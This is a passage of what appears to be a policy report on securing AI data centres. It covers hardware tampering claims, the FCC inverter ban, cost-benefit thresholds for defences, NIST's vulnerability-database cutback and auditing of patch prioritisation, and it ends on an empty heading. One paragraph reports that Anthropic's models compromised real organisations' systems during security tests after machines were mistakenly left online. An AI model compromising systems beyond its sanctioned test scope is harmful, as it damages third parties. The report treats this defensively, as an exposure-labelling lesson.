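Evidence of actual sabotage is much weaker. In May 2025 Reuters reported (republished by TechCentral) that US experts had taken apart Chinese solar inverters and found undocumented communication devices. They had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The story relied on two anonymous sources, who wouldn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo".

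The Department of Energy's laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. The resulting analysis, dated 20 January 2026 and described by Reuters reporter Groom, found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions. Two inverters differed from their documents, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless. A plausible innocent explanation is that the documents often list only the communication features that the manufacturer has switched on.

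This makes widespread tampering less likely but doesn't rule it out. If 5% of Chinese inverters had a hidden radio, a random sample of 30 would include none of them 21% of the time (0.95^30 = 0.21). The inspection is even weaker evidence against tampering aimed at one buyer, whose units may never reach a government laboratory. It also covered only inverters, so the claim about batteries remains unconfirmed.

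The best-known claim about transformers is harder to defend. Harris and Harris write that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers. They cite CBN's *'A Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, where the claim comes from a single consultant, Joe Weiss. Alrich (2020), another grid-security consultant, disputed Weiss's account at the time and had never heard of a "hardware backdoor".

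US officials took the possibility seriously. Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250 Ton Chinese Power Transformer* describes how a federal utility bought a Chinese transformer for nearly $3 million, then sent it to Sandia National Laboratories instead of the Colorado substation it was meant for. The diversion suggests that officials were suspicious, but it isn't evidence that Sandia found anything.

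In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese factories had supplied tampered hardware for servers made by the American company Supermicro, potentially compromising about 30 companies. Little-Limbago and Clark note in *Ghosts in the Energy Supply Chain* that neither the US government nor any American company has corroborated the story, although Bloomberg stands by it.

Hardware tampering does happen, however. In 2024, pagers and walkie-talkies that Hezbollah members carried exploded, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands. The attackers had used front companies and planted explosives inside the devices. The LiteLLM compromise is a confirmed case of software tampering.

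The pager attack is good evidence that a determined state can get altered hardware to a chosen victim, but it hardly changes the odds that any particular power transformer contains a back door. It should worry a frontier AI developer more than an ordinary company, because the attackers picked their target in advance and a frontier developer is more likely to be singled out. A developer can make such targeting harder by choosing units at random from a supplier's general stock instead of accepting ones the supplier has set aside for it.

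### The ban on new foreign inverters

The US government restricted foreign inverters because of the country's dependence on them and the harm they could be used to do. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added them to its Covered List, which prevents new models from getting the authorisation they need for sale. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a security review on how foreign firms or governments could, for example, turn inverters off or use them for surveillance. The quoted passages mention no case in which anyone had done so.

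Acting before there is proof is reasonable, because the first proof might be a blackout. But the ban removes only part of the danger. Martin explains that it doesn't affect inverters already in use, or new purchases of models that the FCC had already authorised. *It Happened*, by the law firm Stoel Rives, adds that exemptions depend on a commitment to manufacture in the United States, not on security. Moving a factory doesn't by itself secure the software that controls its products.

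Three weeks later the FCC (2026) limited the ban to inverters designed to work in parallel with the grid and clarified that it covers wired as well as wireless connections. Casper (2026), in *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*, quotes FCC commissioner Anna Gomez on companies' concern about the "haphazard and chaotic" way the agency has been expanding the list.

The narrower ban makes sense for the grid but less for a data centre. The Department of War reasoned that inverters that can't connect to the grid pose only local risks, which their owners can generally manage. Backup power systems in data centres also contain inverters, many of which never send power to the grid. If these fail, the data centre may stop even though the grid is unaffected, so a device the ban doesn't cover isn't necessarily safe for an operator's own site.

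### The claim of a $20,000 attack

The most alarming public estimate for data centres comes from Harris and Harris, who toured one with former special forces operators in November 2024. One operator thought someone could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. Asked how long it would take to get back online, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude that a $20,000 to $30,000 attack could put a $2 billion site out of action for over six months. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* gives the better-known version of $20,000 and six months to a year.

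The Harrises have redacted the method, the component and part of the security lead's answer. They have good reason to hide the details of a cheap attack, but outsiders can't check the claim without them. Readers can't tell whether other sites have the same weakness, whether the price includes planning and getting close to the building, or whether a spare part would shorten the outage. The cost is one person's estimate and the delay is another's guess, and the Harrises don't describe a test of the attack. On the scale of evidence used for software flaws, the claim is a reasoned possibility, the weakest grade, although it comes from people with relevant experience.

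Perrigo reports that the Harrises also heard of a real attack on one component of a similar site that, if successful, would have shut the site down for months. That would be much stronger evidence, but the account doesn't identify the site or the component either. The Harrises say they have circulated the full report in the White House, so officials may be able to judge it better than the public can.

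Even without the hidden details, an operator can act on the warning by listing each component whose loss alone would stop the whole site, then checking how easily someone could reach it and how long replacing it would take. The Harrises write that simple, cheap add-ons could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, so even a sceptic might find some protection worth buying.

The $2 billion is the value of the site, not the loss from an outage. If the equipment has a useful life of five years, the site loses $400 million of value a year. An outage of six to twelve months would cost $200 million to $400 million in lost use, plus repairs and any compensation to customers.

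### Acting without a known probability

Nobody can calculate the chance of such an attack from past cases, but an operator can work out how high the chance would have to be for a defence to pay for itself. Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of a loss *L*. If the probability of an attack during the measure's useful life is *p*, the measure saves *prL* on average. It is worth buying if this is more than *C*, which means

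*p* > *C* ÷ (*rL*).

If a $20 million measure would halve a $2 billion loss, the threshold is

$20 million ÷ (0.5 × $2 billion) = 2%.

The operator only needs to know whether the probability is above 2%, or about 0.2% a year for a measure that lasts ten years.

The threshold depends heavily on the estimated loss. If the attack causes a year's outage and wastes $400 million, the same measure is worth buying only if the probability of attack is above 10%. If it wastes $200 million, the threshold is 20%. An operator that counts the whole value of the site as lost could therefore buy a defence that isn't worth the money. The loss estimate matters less for cheap measures. An add-on that costs $200,000 and halves a $200 million loss is worth buying if the probability is above 0.2%.

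The operator can't decide using the rule alone when the threshold falls within the range of believable estimates. If the threshold is 2%, and some experts think the chance is 0.1% while others think it is 10%, the decision depends on who is right. The operator then has to look for better evidence or a cheaper measure.

Break-even analysis is also unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. A $20 million measure that halves a $1 trillion loss is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 0.004%, but nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to tell whether it is above that threshold. Almost any frightening story would justify the spending. An operator should therefore ask for as much evidence of the size of the loss as of the chance of an attack.

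Attackers can also adapt, which makes *r* easy to overestimate. A wall around the transformers might stop every attack on them, but it hardly reduces the expected loss if an attacker can damage the cooling plant just as easily. The operator should estimate how much loss the measure would prevent once attackers switch to the next easiest target.

Average losses are also the wrong guide for a company that a single attack could bankrupt. Such a company might sensibly pay more for protection than it would save on average, as people do when they buy insurance.

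### Putting slow measures first

The break-even rule compares buying a defence now with never buying it. An operator can also wait for better evidence, but only if it can still add the defence later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with the measures that take longest to put in place. The March 2026 draft is for systems at the highest of RAND's five security levels, which need protection from the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre companies.

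The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to have it in operation within six months of deciding they need it. Any work that takes longer than six months has to start before that decision. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on construction, hardware procurement, and the staff and procedures that take years to build up.

Some of these measures are part of the building. Rooms that hold the weights need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leaks, and power conditioning that stops secrets from leaking through the power line. Other measures depend on chip designers. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that keep their memory private even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Such features take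 years to build, so AI developers have to ask for them while chip makers are still designing the next generation.

For supply chains, the standard calls for developers to list their suppliers by importance, keep assessing them, test components for tampering and pass the same requirements on to subcontractors. Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that an attacker who has compromised one still can't read the traffic.

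Harris and Harris doubt that inspection can stop a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every step from the mine to the finished installation. No operator can do that soon, and Harris and Harris expect that moving production to the United States or its allies would take years. Using two independent suppliers is a weaker defence, but it is available now and can work even if nobody detects the tampering.

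Starting early can make sense even if the operator will probably never need SL5. Suppose shielded rooms would cost $20 million to include in a new building or $100 million to add to a finished one, and the chance of needing them is *q*. Waiting costs $100 million × *q* on average, so building them now is cheaper if *q* is above 20%.

The operator may also have a middle option, such as spending $2 million now on stronger floors and extra space to reduce the later cost to $40 million. The average cost would then be $2 million + $40 million × *q*, the lowest of the three when *q* is between about 3% and 45%. Because that range is so wide, the operator can choose this option without knowing the exact value of *q*.

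Lead time shows when an operator has to decide but not whether a measure is worth having, so a list sorted only by lead time would put a useless feature near the top if it took three years to build. The standard is also a first draft, and its writers expect to change it substantially. They acknowledge, for example, that its limits on moving data between secure areas might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A developer that follows every detail now could spend years building the wrong thing, which is another reason to prefer adaptable options.

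### Whether speculative threats crowd out known ones

Critics of this approach can fairly object that an operator with unpatched servers shouldn't be paying for radio shielding. Suppose $2 million of extra repairs would cut the chance of a breach through known flaws from 10% to 5%, and a breach would cost $500 million. The repairs would save $25 million on average, or $12.50 per dollar spent. The $20 million measure that halves a $2 billion loss would save $1 per dollar if the chance of an attack is 2%, and $5 if it is 10%. Both may be worth buying, but the operator should pay for the repairs first.

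The objection is strongest when both jobs need the same specialists. A firmware engineer who spends a month taking an inverter apart can't spend that month updating management controllers. The objection is weaker for construction, which needs different workers.

An operator can use the break-even rule to decide which measures are worth having, and lead times to work out which decisions it has to make now. Suppose that in December 2026 a company is designing a site that will open in January 2029. The figures are invented, and costs and losses are in millions of dollars.

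| Measure | Cost | Loss it addresses | Share removed | Pays above | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block remote access to backup power | 0.2 | 100 | 50% | 0.4% | December 2028 |
| Keep a spare transformer | 5 | 200 | 80% | 3.1% | January 2027 |
| Buy cooling controls from two manufacturers | 2 | 100 | 40% | 5% | January 2028 |
| Shield the rooms that hold the weights | 20 | 500 | 20% | 20% | January 2027 |

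The company has to decide about the transformer and the shielding within a month. The transformer is the easier decision, because ordinary breakdowns count towards the 3.1% threshold as well as attacks, and a large site might pass it on breakdowns alone. The shielding pays for itself only if the chance of the attack it prevents is above 20%. A company that isn't confident of that can reserve the space and postpone the rest.

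The company should write a block on remote access into the new site's design now, even though it could wait two years, because the block costs so little. It should also block remote access now at any site it already runs. It has a year to decide about the cooling controls and can use that time to have somebody examine the ones it plans to buy, as long as this doesn't take engineers away from urgent repairs.

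## How governments divide limited attention

Governments have limited staff and money, so they also have to triage. They decide which flaws public analysts study, which industries get special protection and which security rules take effect first. Private companies have no say in these choices, but the choices can affect them even when no rule applies to them. For example, if a public database doesn't list the products a flaw affects, a scanner may miss that flaw in the company's servers.

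### Why NIST stopped analysing every flaw

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE record that reached the National Vulnerability Database. Analysts add severity scores, the product lists that scanners use, the type of weakness and labels for the references, which NIST calls *enrichment*.

On 15 April NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only some records from then on. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

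Contract and funding problems added to the backlog, along with growth. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when the contract for NIST's analysts lapsed. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor couldn't take part in the renewal, but it didn't have a new contract until May 2024 or a fully trained team until November. CISA, which had provided about half of the database's funding in 2023, had also stopped paying.

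NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspector general's staff calculated that meeting that deadline would have required finishing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST's analysts had never finished more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

Under the new policy, NIST gives priority to three groups, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* sets out:

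- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in *critical software*, a category from a 2021 executive order that includes programs with special privileges or direct access to computing resources

NIST labels other flaws "Not Scheduled". *Vulnerability Status* explains that a flaw may get this label because it is outside the three groups or because NIST lacks the resources to analyse it. Two days after the announcement, NIST revised the text to call these flaws "lowest priority". They stay in the database with whatever information their submitters supplied. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, but NIST promises to do the work only as resources allow.

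NIST also applied the "Not Scheduled" label to the backlog, meaning every waiting record published before 1 March 2026. *NVD Gives Up* (Jericho, 2026) compared the database's public dashboard before and after the change. The total rose by 29,209, from 94,546 under the old label to 123,755 under "Not Scheduled", while the queue for analysis shrank from 32,495 to 3,255.

A day later the "Not Scheduled" total dropped by almost 20,000 without a matching rise in the queue, and Jericho wondered whether the numbers meant anything. A likely explanation, based on NIST's announcement, is that NIST was moving older records in batches from that category into one for records that had changed after enrichment. Roughly 29,000 is therefore a better measure of how many flaws lost their place in the queue than the full 123,755.

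### What the cutback achieved

Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted what happened to the records published between 15 April and 15 June.

| Stage | CVE records | Share of all published |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13,441 | 100% |
| Chosen for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Given a severity score by NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

Bos's company sells enrichment, so it benefits if NIST's work looks inadequate. Even so, the table shows a milder cutback than the announcement might suggest, since NIST still chose most new flaws to analyse. Its median time to analyse a flaw fell from more than ten days in January to about two in June. As Bos points out, that median leaves out flaws still waiting, so the real delay is longer.

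The reliability of the scores is a bigger concern than their small number. NIST no longer routinely scores a flaw if the organisation that submitted it has already done so, and nearly 80% of the CVE Program's participants were supplying scores by August 2025. NIST's officials worry that suppliers may understate the severity of flaws in their own products. Even careful scorers disagree. When the inspector general's specialists scored 69 flaws twice, with a different person each time, the two sets of answers matched for only eight flaws.

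Missing product lists are a bigger problem, because no other federal agency makes them. CISA's Vulnrichment programme used to, but it stopped in December 2024, partly because the work took so long. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck warns that many flaws now have "no clear path to enrichment" for organisations that rely on NIST alone (The Hacker News, 2026). David Lindner of Contrast Security is more positive and argues that defenders should concentrate on the KEV catalog and on how exploitable each flaw is. His advice helps a team decide what to repair first, but the team still has to find out which of its machines have the flaw.

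The two agencies also did some of the same work. The inspector general's staff found at least 21,000 cases in which NIST and CISA had completed the same task for the same flaw, at a cost to NIST of about $200,000. The sum is small, but the analysts' time was scarce. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends better coordination between agencies. (ITIF is a technology policy think tank.)

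Coordination will be difficult if neither NIST nor CISA wants the slowest job, producing product lists. Jon Boyens, whose division at NIST manages the database, told an advisory board that operational work was "very costly and outside of our bailiwick", Cybersecurity Dive reported. He also doubted that CISA's programme would solve the backlog. Congress or the White House could settle the matter by assigning the lists to one agency and funding the work.

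### Whether AI software falls outside the criteria

One worry is that the new policy leaves out most AI software libraries. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists categories of critical software that include operating systems, web browsers and backup software. None is specific to AI, so a library for training or running models has no obvious place among them.

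There are several other ways to qualify, however. The list covers container environments, which AI clusters depend on, and "in specific cases" the libraries that listed software needs to work. A library also qualifies if a federal agency uses it, whatever the library does. Any AI flaw in the KEV catalog qualifies automatically, as the LiteLLM and Langflow flaws did.

Two records for vLLM, the program for running models from the six-flaw example, show what NIST does in practice. NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* covers a flaw that lets a malicious model file run an attacker's code when vLLM is in a particular mode. NIST received the record on 22 June 2026 and added the list of affected versions two days later. NIST's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) covers a flaw that can crash the program. NIST added a product list and its own severity score to that record within six days.

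Other vLLM flaws got less attention. NIST's *CVE-2026-73555 Detail* (2026) describes error messages that reveal usernames and file locations. The entry appeared in the database on 13 August, and by late August NIST had added neither a score nor a product list. NIST's *CVE-2026-9540 Detail* describes a way to disrupt the service, with a public exploit, and also has no NIST score. Because NIST now often leaves scoring to others, a missing score alone is weak evidence that a flaw got less attention.

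The claim is therefore wrong for vLLM, at least as a general rule, but it may still be right for small, specialised libraries that no agency is known to use. NIST's criteria don't include a list of the software that agencies run, so a library's developers can't check in advance whether agencies use it. Jericho doubts that NIST has a complete list, since many agencies couldn't accurately list their own software.

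An AI company shouldn't rely on NIST to tell it whether a new flaw affects its machines. It can keep its own list of AI packages and versions, including the libraries that other packages install, and compare that list directly with CVE records and developers' announcements. If NIST hasn't scheduled a serious flaw in an important library for analysis, emailing the agency about it takes little effort.

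### A catalogue of threats to AI data centres

NIST also decides which threats to write guidance about. In its draft SP 800-239 on AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson single out firmware as especially significant, but the draft is closer to an organised list of threats than a ranking. An operator that has found both weak firmware protection and poorly guarded storage would still have to estimate which to fix first.

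A single national ranking of threats would be hard to justify because sites differ in what they have to lose. Leaks between customers might be the top priority at a cloud company but hardly matter at a site with only one user. NIST could instead publish separate rankings for a few common types of site, as RAND did for different classes of attacker.

Omissions from a list can also influence priorities. The draft leaves power and cooling to a separate effort, which is a sensible way to divide the writing. But those were the two most urgent problems for the hypothetical company that serves hospitals, and it would miss both if it used the draft as its whole checklist.

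### Gold Eagle

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, EO 14409, on 2 June 2026. It directs the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. According to the clause quoted by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning so that participants don't interfere with each other, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

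The Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, an AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, in July. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritising flaws from across industries, using the government's existing powers and resources.

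The launch announcement doesn't explain how Gold Eagle ranks those flaws, or state how many it had received or helped to fix. CISA has published its conditions for adding a flaw to the KEV catalog, which McDonald Hopkins considers less dynamic than Gold Eagle. Without similar criteria for Gold Eagle, an AI company can't tell whether a flaw in its gateway would rank above one in banking software. The comparison is relevant because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's launch statement emphasised protecting financial institutions.

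*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, objects that the order covers how to benchmark flaws found by machines but not how defenders learn about them. This is a little harsh, because the clause does mention distributing patches, though assigning that task doesn't settle who must tell whom about a flaw, or how soon. A maintainer has to know about a flaw before patching it, and an operator might want a warning before the patch is ready so that it can block outside access.

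Gold Eagle could help most by removing duplicates. Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws contains more than 1,600 of them. If each one took a maintainer four hours to check, the total would be 6,400 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A clearinghouse that merged matching reports before sending them on could save much of that time.

Gold Eagle can't do much about the rest of the delay unless it also provides people to confirm flaws and write fixes. Without them, more reports would only lengthen the maintainers' queue. A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be very useful to a foreign spy, so Gold Eagle should hold the technical details of each flaw for as short a time as possible and show them only to those who need them for the repair.

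### How federal buying rules reach AI companies

Cloud companies run many of the systems that federal agencies use. FedRAMP, which approves their services, is adopting deadlines that match those in CISA's June directive. An AI company that sells its models to agencies through an approved service will have to meet these deadlines.

FedRAMP traditionally gave cloud companies 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one. The risk rating came from the flaw's severity score in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, if it had one. Bos argues that relying on NIST's scores no longer works, since only a fifth of new flaws now get one. Companies could use their scanner's rating instead, but then two companies might have different deadlines for the same flaw because they use different scanners.

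CISA's table avoids the problem because it doesn't use severity scores. It also changes the deadlines. Depending on the answers to CISA's four questions, a flaw that used to have to be fixed within 30 days might now have to be fixed within three days, or might be able to wait for the next upgrade.

FedRAMP had already started to move away from severity scores. A standard it issued in 2025 rates flaws by whether they are realistically exploitable, whether they can be reached from the internet, and how much harm they could do to the agencies that use the service. The last criterion partly makes up for the biggest gap in CISA's table, which leaves out the value of what a machine holds. But it covers harm to the government's own work, and that harm may be slight if a thief copies a model and leaves the service running.

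FedRAMP also approves particular services, so its approval may not cover a developer's separate training cluster. The developer could meet every deadline on the machines that serve federal customers while leaving an early copy of the same weights on a neglected server elsewhere. An agency that wants the model itself protected would have to require that in its contract.

### Whether AI should be a critical-infrastructure sector

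The US government's 2024 policy on critical infrastructure makes at least one federal agency responsible for each of 16 sectors, but AI isn't one of them. An AI data centre's servers fall under the information technology sector, its outside links under communications and its electricity supply under energy, but no agency is clearly responsible for the site as a whole.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in August 2026 for making AI its own sector. The proposed Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act is part of the same debate. A separate sector would give AI companies one agency to call during an attack, and that agency could combine evidence from competitors that don't normally share it. This could especially help detect state attackers, who may use a method against only two or three developers. The agency could also push companies to prevent losses that would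 fall mostly on other people.

Brookings and the Atlantic Council have warned that broad labels weaken priorities. An agency with enough staff to inspect 60 sites a year can visit each site twice a year if a label covers 30 sites, but only once every 20 years on average if it covers 1,200. The label "AI" could easily become that broad, since it might include frontier training clusters, small companies that rent a few GPUs and any business with a chatbot on its website.

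The usual definition of "critical" also fits some AI risks poorly. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. An outage at an AI company might meet that test if hospitals depend on its model, but the theft of a secret model's weights might not, because the original would keep working. Making AI a new critical infrastructure sector could therefore lead officials to concentrate on backup power at sites where protecting the weights matters far more.

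Labeling AI infrastructure a critical sector wouldn't provide much protection by itself. Most of what the US government offers critical sectors is voluntary, such as advice and shared warnings, and binding rules usually need separate legislation. Companies might get the label years before anyone has the money or legal power to inspect them.

A better first step would be a short list of sites and companies, chosen by what the country would lose if an attack succeeded. A 2013 executive order set a precedent when it required the Department of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic for a region or the country. That order excluded commercial IT products and consumer IT services, so officials would need different criteria for AI. They could ask whether stopping a site would endanger people, and whether the site holds a model whose theft would seriously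 harm national security. A site that met either test would get attention, and officials could use the answers to decide which kind of protection it needed.

Such a list would leave out some companies that later become important, so officials would have to review it often. It would also be worth stealing, so they might reasonably keep it secret. But if Congress does create an AI sector, the agency in charge will need a similar list on its first day to decide where to send its inspectors.

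### How the EU ranks organisations

A 2022 European Union law, the NIS2 directive, covers 18 sectors and ranks the organisations in them mainly by sector and size. Cloud and data-centre providers belong to digital infrastructure, one of the sectors the EU considers highly critical. Large providers are generally "essential" entities, which authorities can inspect even if nothing has gone wrong. Medium-sized ones are generally "important" entities, which authorities supervise only after evidence of a problem.

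This spares inspectors from treating every company alike, but size is only a rough measure of risk. A small company might hold a valuable model, while a large one might run only models that anyone can download. The directive's preamble also excludes data centres that a company owns and runs solely for its own use. A developer's private training site could therefore fall outside the data centre category, although the developer's other services might bring the company under the directive. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, includes such sites if they have a capacity of at least 10 megawatts.

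The EU is also reducing its dependence on American vulnerability data. The CVE Program nearly collapsed in 2025, when its US federal funding was about to run out. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told Help Net Security that such an important service shouldn't depend too heavily on a potential "single point of failure". When NIST cut back in April 2026, ENISA was becoming one of the CVE Program's top-level authorities and building up European vulnerability services.

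A second public source of analysis would be valuable to AI companies if it covered flaws that NIST has not scheduled for analysis, such as those in libraries that European hospitals use and US agencies don't. It would be much less valuable if ENISA's analysts duplicated work on well-known flaws, as NIST's and CISA's did. The agencies could avoid this by publishing machine-readable lists of the flaws they plan to analyse before starting work.

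## Checking whether the ranking works

The size of a company's backlog doesn't show whether it ranks its security flaws well or neglects them. Either kind of company can have thousands of unrepaired flaws and a policy that explains why, and CISA itself tells agencies to defer action on low-risk flaws. An auditor can learn more by picking one deferred flaw and asking which machines have it, why the team put off the repair, and who has to review it later. A team that ranks its work can answer from records it made when it deferred the repair.

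### Missing machines and wrong exposure data

If a machine isn't in the inventory, its flaws never enter the queue, so an incomplete inventory makes a team's results look better. The usual sign of a gap is a machine that appears in purchase records, cloud bills or network logs but not in the inventory.

Comparing the inventory with the network logs gives a rough count of the machines missing from the inventory. Suppose the inventory has 4,800 machines. An auditor picks 500 machines at random from the logs and finds 475 of them, or 95%, in the inventory. The site then has 4,800 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5,050 machines, so around 250 are missing. The true number could be higher, because some machines may be on neither list. Management controllers are especially easy to miss, since they sit inside servers that the inventory already counts. The auditor should also read the scanning logs, because a clean scan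 may only mean that the scanner couldn't log in. CISA's *BOD 23-01* guidance treats these logs as performance data.

A machine can also be listed with the wrong label. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised real organisations' systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the test prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the machines online. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, neither Anthropic nor the testing company, Irregular, knew about the connection until additional monitoring revealed it, although the earliest incident dated from April.

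The problem there was that the machines could reach the internet, whereas CISA's question about exposure is whether outsiders can reach the machine. An operator worried about theft should test both inbound and outbound connections, because a thief also has to get the weights out.

In CERT/CC's version of CISA's decision table, a wrong answer about whether a machine is exposed to the public internet leads to a wrong deadline for six of the eight combinations of the other three answers. OffSeq's *How CISA BOD 26-04 Redefines Vulnerability Management* cites a Tenable analysis which found that taking a machine off the public internet can give 76.7% of its flaws a longer deadline. Labelling the machine internal without disconnecting it would extend the same deadlines while leaving it exposed. An auditor should therefore try to connect from outside to a sample of the machines labelled internal.

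### Missing answers about a flaw

According to CISA's directive, the agency publishes answers to three of the four questions for every CVE number. But Garrity counted such assessments for only 45.8% of CVEs in June 2026. For the rest, agencies have to work out for themselves whether attackers can automate an attack and how much control they would gain. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells its own automated assessments and says they cover 90%. The gap may matter less if most of the missing assessments are for old flaws in software that few people still run, but Garrity doesn't break the figure down by age.

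A team or its software might mistakenly treat a blank as a "no". An unlisted flaw with two blanks on an exposed machine would then get a 60-day deadline. If the true answers were "automatable" and "total control", the deadline should have been three days.

CISA's guide to its earlier SSVC tree has no "unknown" option, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption. This avoids delay, but later readers can't tell an assumption from a finding unless the analyst records which it was. FedRAMP's new rules (2026) are stricter and require cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, and companies that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

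FedRAMP's assumption is safer but creates more urgent work, some of it unnecessary. A private operator short of staff could use it only for exposed machines and the few systems it can't do without, and have analysts fill in the other blanks when they have time. Many identical answers with no source or date are a sign that nobody has filled in the blanks.

### Minor flaws that combine into a serious attack

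The LiteLLM and Starlette flaws were worse together than either was alone. AI may make such combinations easier to find. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a video in which Anthropic's researchers say that Mythos might find five flaws in one program and link them into a single attack. Anthropic has an interest in making its model sound powerful, but Nathan Smolenski, the security chief of Qualys, also warns that AI can link flaws that would each count as low severity (Zorz, 2026, *Qualys CISO on what security teams can do as exploit campaigns grow*).

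A team that scores flaws one at a time won't notice this until an attacker or a hired tester follows such a route. The team can find it earlier by mapping the routes to the most valuable systems and looking for steps that many of them share. For example, three flaws might let an outsider into a gateway, one might let anyone there steal an administrator's login, and four might let that login reach the model weights. That makes 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 routes. Repairing the login flaw closes all 12, even if it has the lowest score, while repairing one gateway flaw closes four and repairing one of the last four flaws closes three.

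### Patches that cause outages

A team under pressure to meet deadlines may install an update that breaks something. After this happens a few times, the people who run the machines start to resist updates, and the ranking stops mattering. Signs of this include outages soon after updates and a growing number of requests for exemptions.

Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* reports that fewer than 0.1% of more than 40 million automatic patch installations had to be reversed over a year. This is reassuring for ordinary office computers, where Qualys recommends automatic patching, but it is weaker evidence for an AI cluster, where thousands of servers may be identical and one bad update could stop them all. Even Qualys, which sells the patching tool, recommends staged installation for production systems.

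When an operator updates servers in stages, a small trial can miss a faulty update. If an update breaks 5% of servers, a trial on ten will miss the problem 60% of the time (0.95^10 = 0.60), while a trial on 100 will miss it less than 1% of the time. The operator could start with ten to catch total failures, move on to 100, and update the rest only if both groups keep working. The operator also needs a tested way to restore the old version, which can be harder for firmware than for ordinary software.

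### What to do with deferred flaws

Some deferrals never end because nobody has to review them when the original reason no longer applies. In August 2026 CISA added flaws with CVE numbers from 2015 and 2019 to the KEV catalog, and it gave agencies two weeks to fix the 2015 flaw. ComplianceHub describes that flaw as useless to an attacker who isn't already on the machine, which is the sort of flaw a team would sensibly put off and then forget.

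Each deferral therefore needs an owner, an expiry date, some protection in the meantime and a list of events that would reopen the decision. This is a possible record for the Nvidia toolkit flaw on the isolated weights server, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for delay | A training run ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Owner | Head of training operations |
| Isolation | Only two named administrators can start containers |
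| Monitoring | Every new container alerts the security team |
| Expiry | 4 January 2027 |
| Decide again sooner if | Somebody reports an attack or publishes an exploit; the server gains a new network connection; a new flaw makes this one easier to reach; the isolation or monitoring fails |

The owner can't enforce the date without the authority to stop the training run. "Next system upgrade", the longest deadline in CISA's table, also needs a calendar date. If the company postpones the upgrade, the deferral should still expire on the original date and require a new decision.

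An operator can sometimes isolate a vulnerable system instead of fixing the flaw. Qualys notes that CISA's directive accepts isolating a system, reducing the risk in another way or removing the software, and FedRAMP lets cloud companies do the same until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. A later network change can undo the isolation, so the operator should keep the flaw on the deferred list and test the isolation regularly, even if the rules allow marking the flaw as fixed.

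Deferrals that rely on secrecy may need shorter expiry dates when Anthropic starts publishing serious flaws after 30 days and all others after 45. An operator with early notice of a flaw will then have less time before attackers can read about it.

An auditor can spot neglect in these records fairly easily. Common signs are owners who have left the company, hundreds of deferrals with the same expiry date, and renewals that repeat the old reason word for word. Requiring a more senior manager to approve each renewal makes it harder to renew without thinking.

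### Measures that are hard to game

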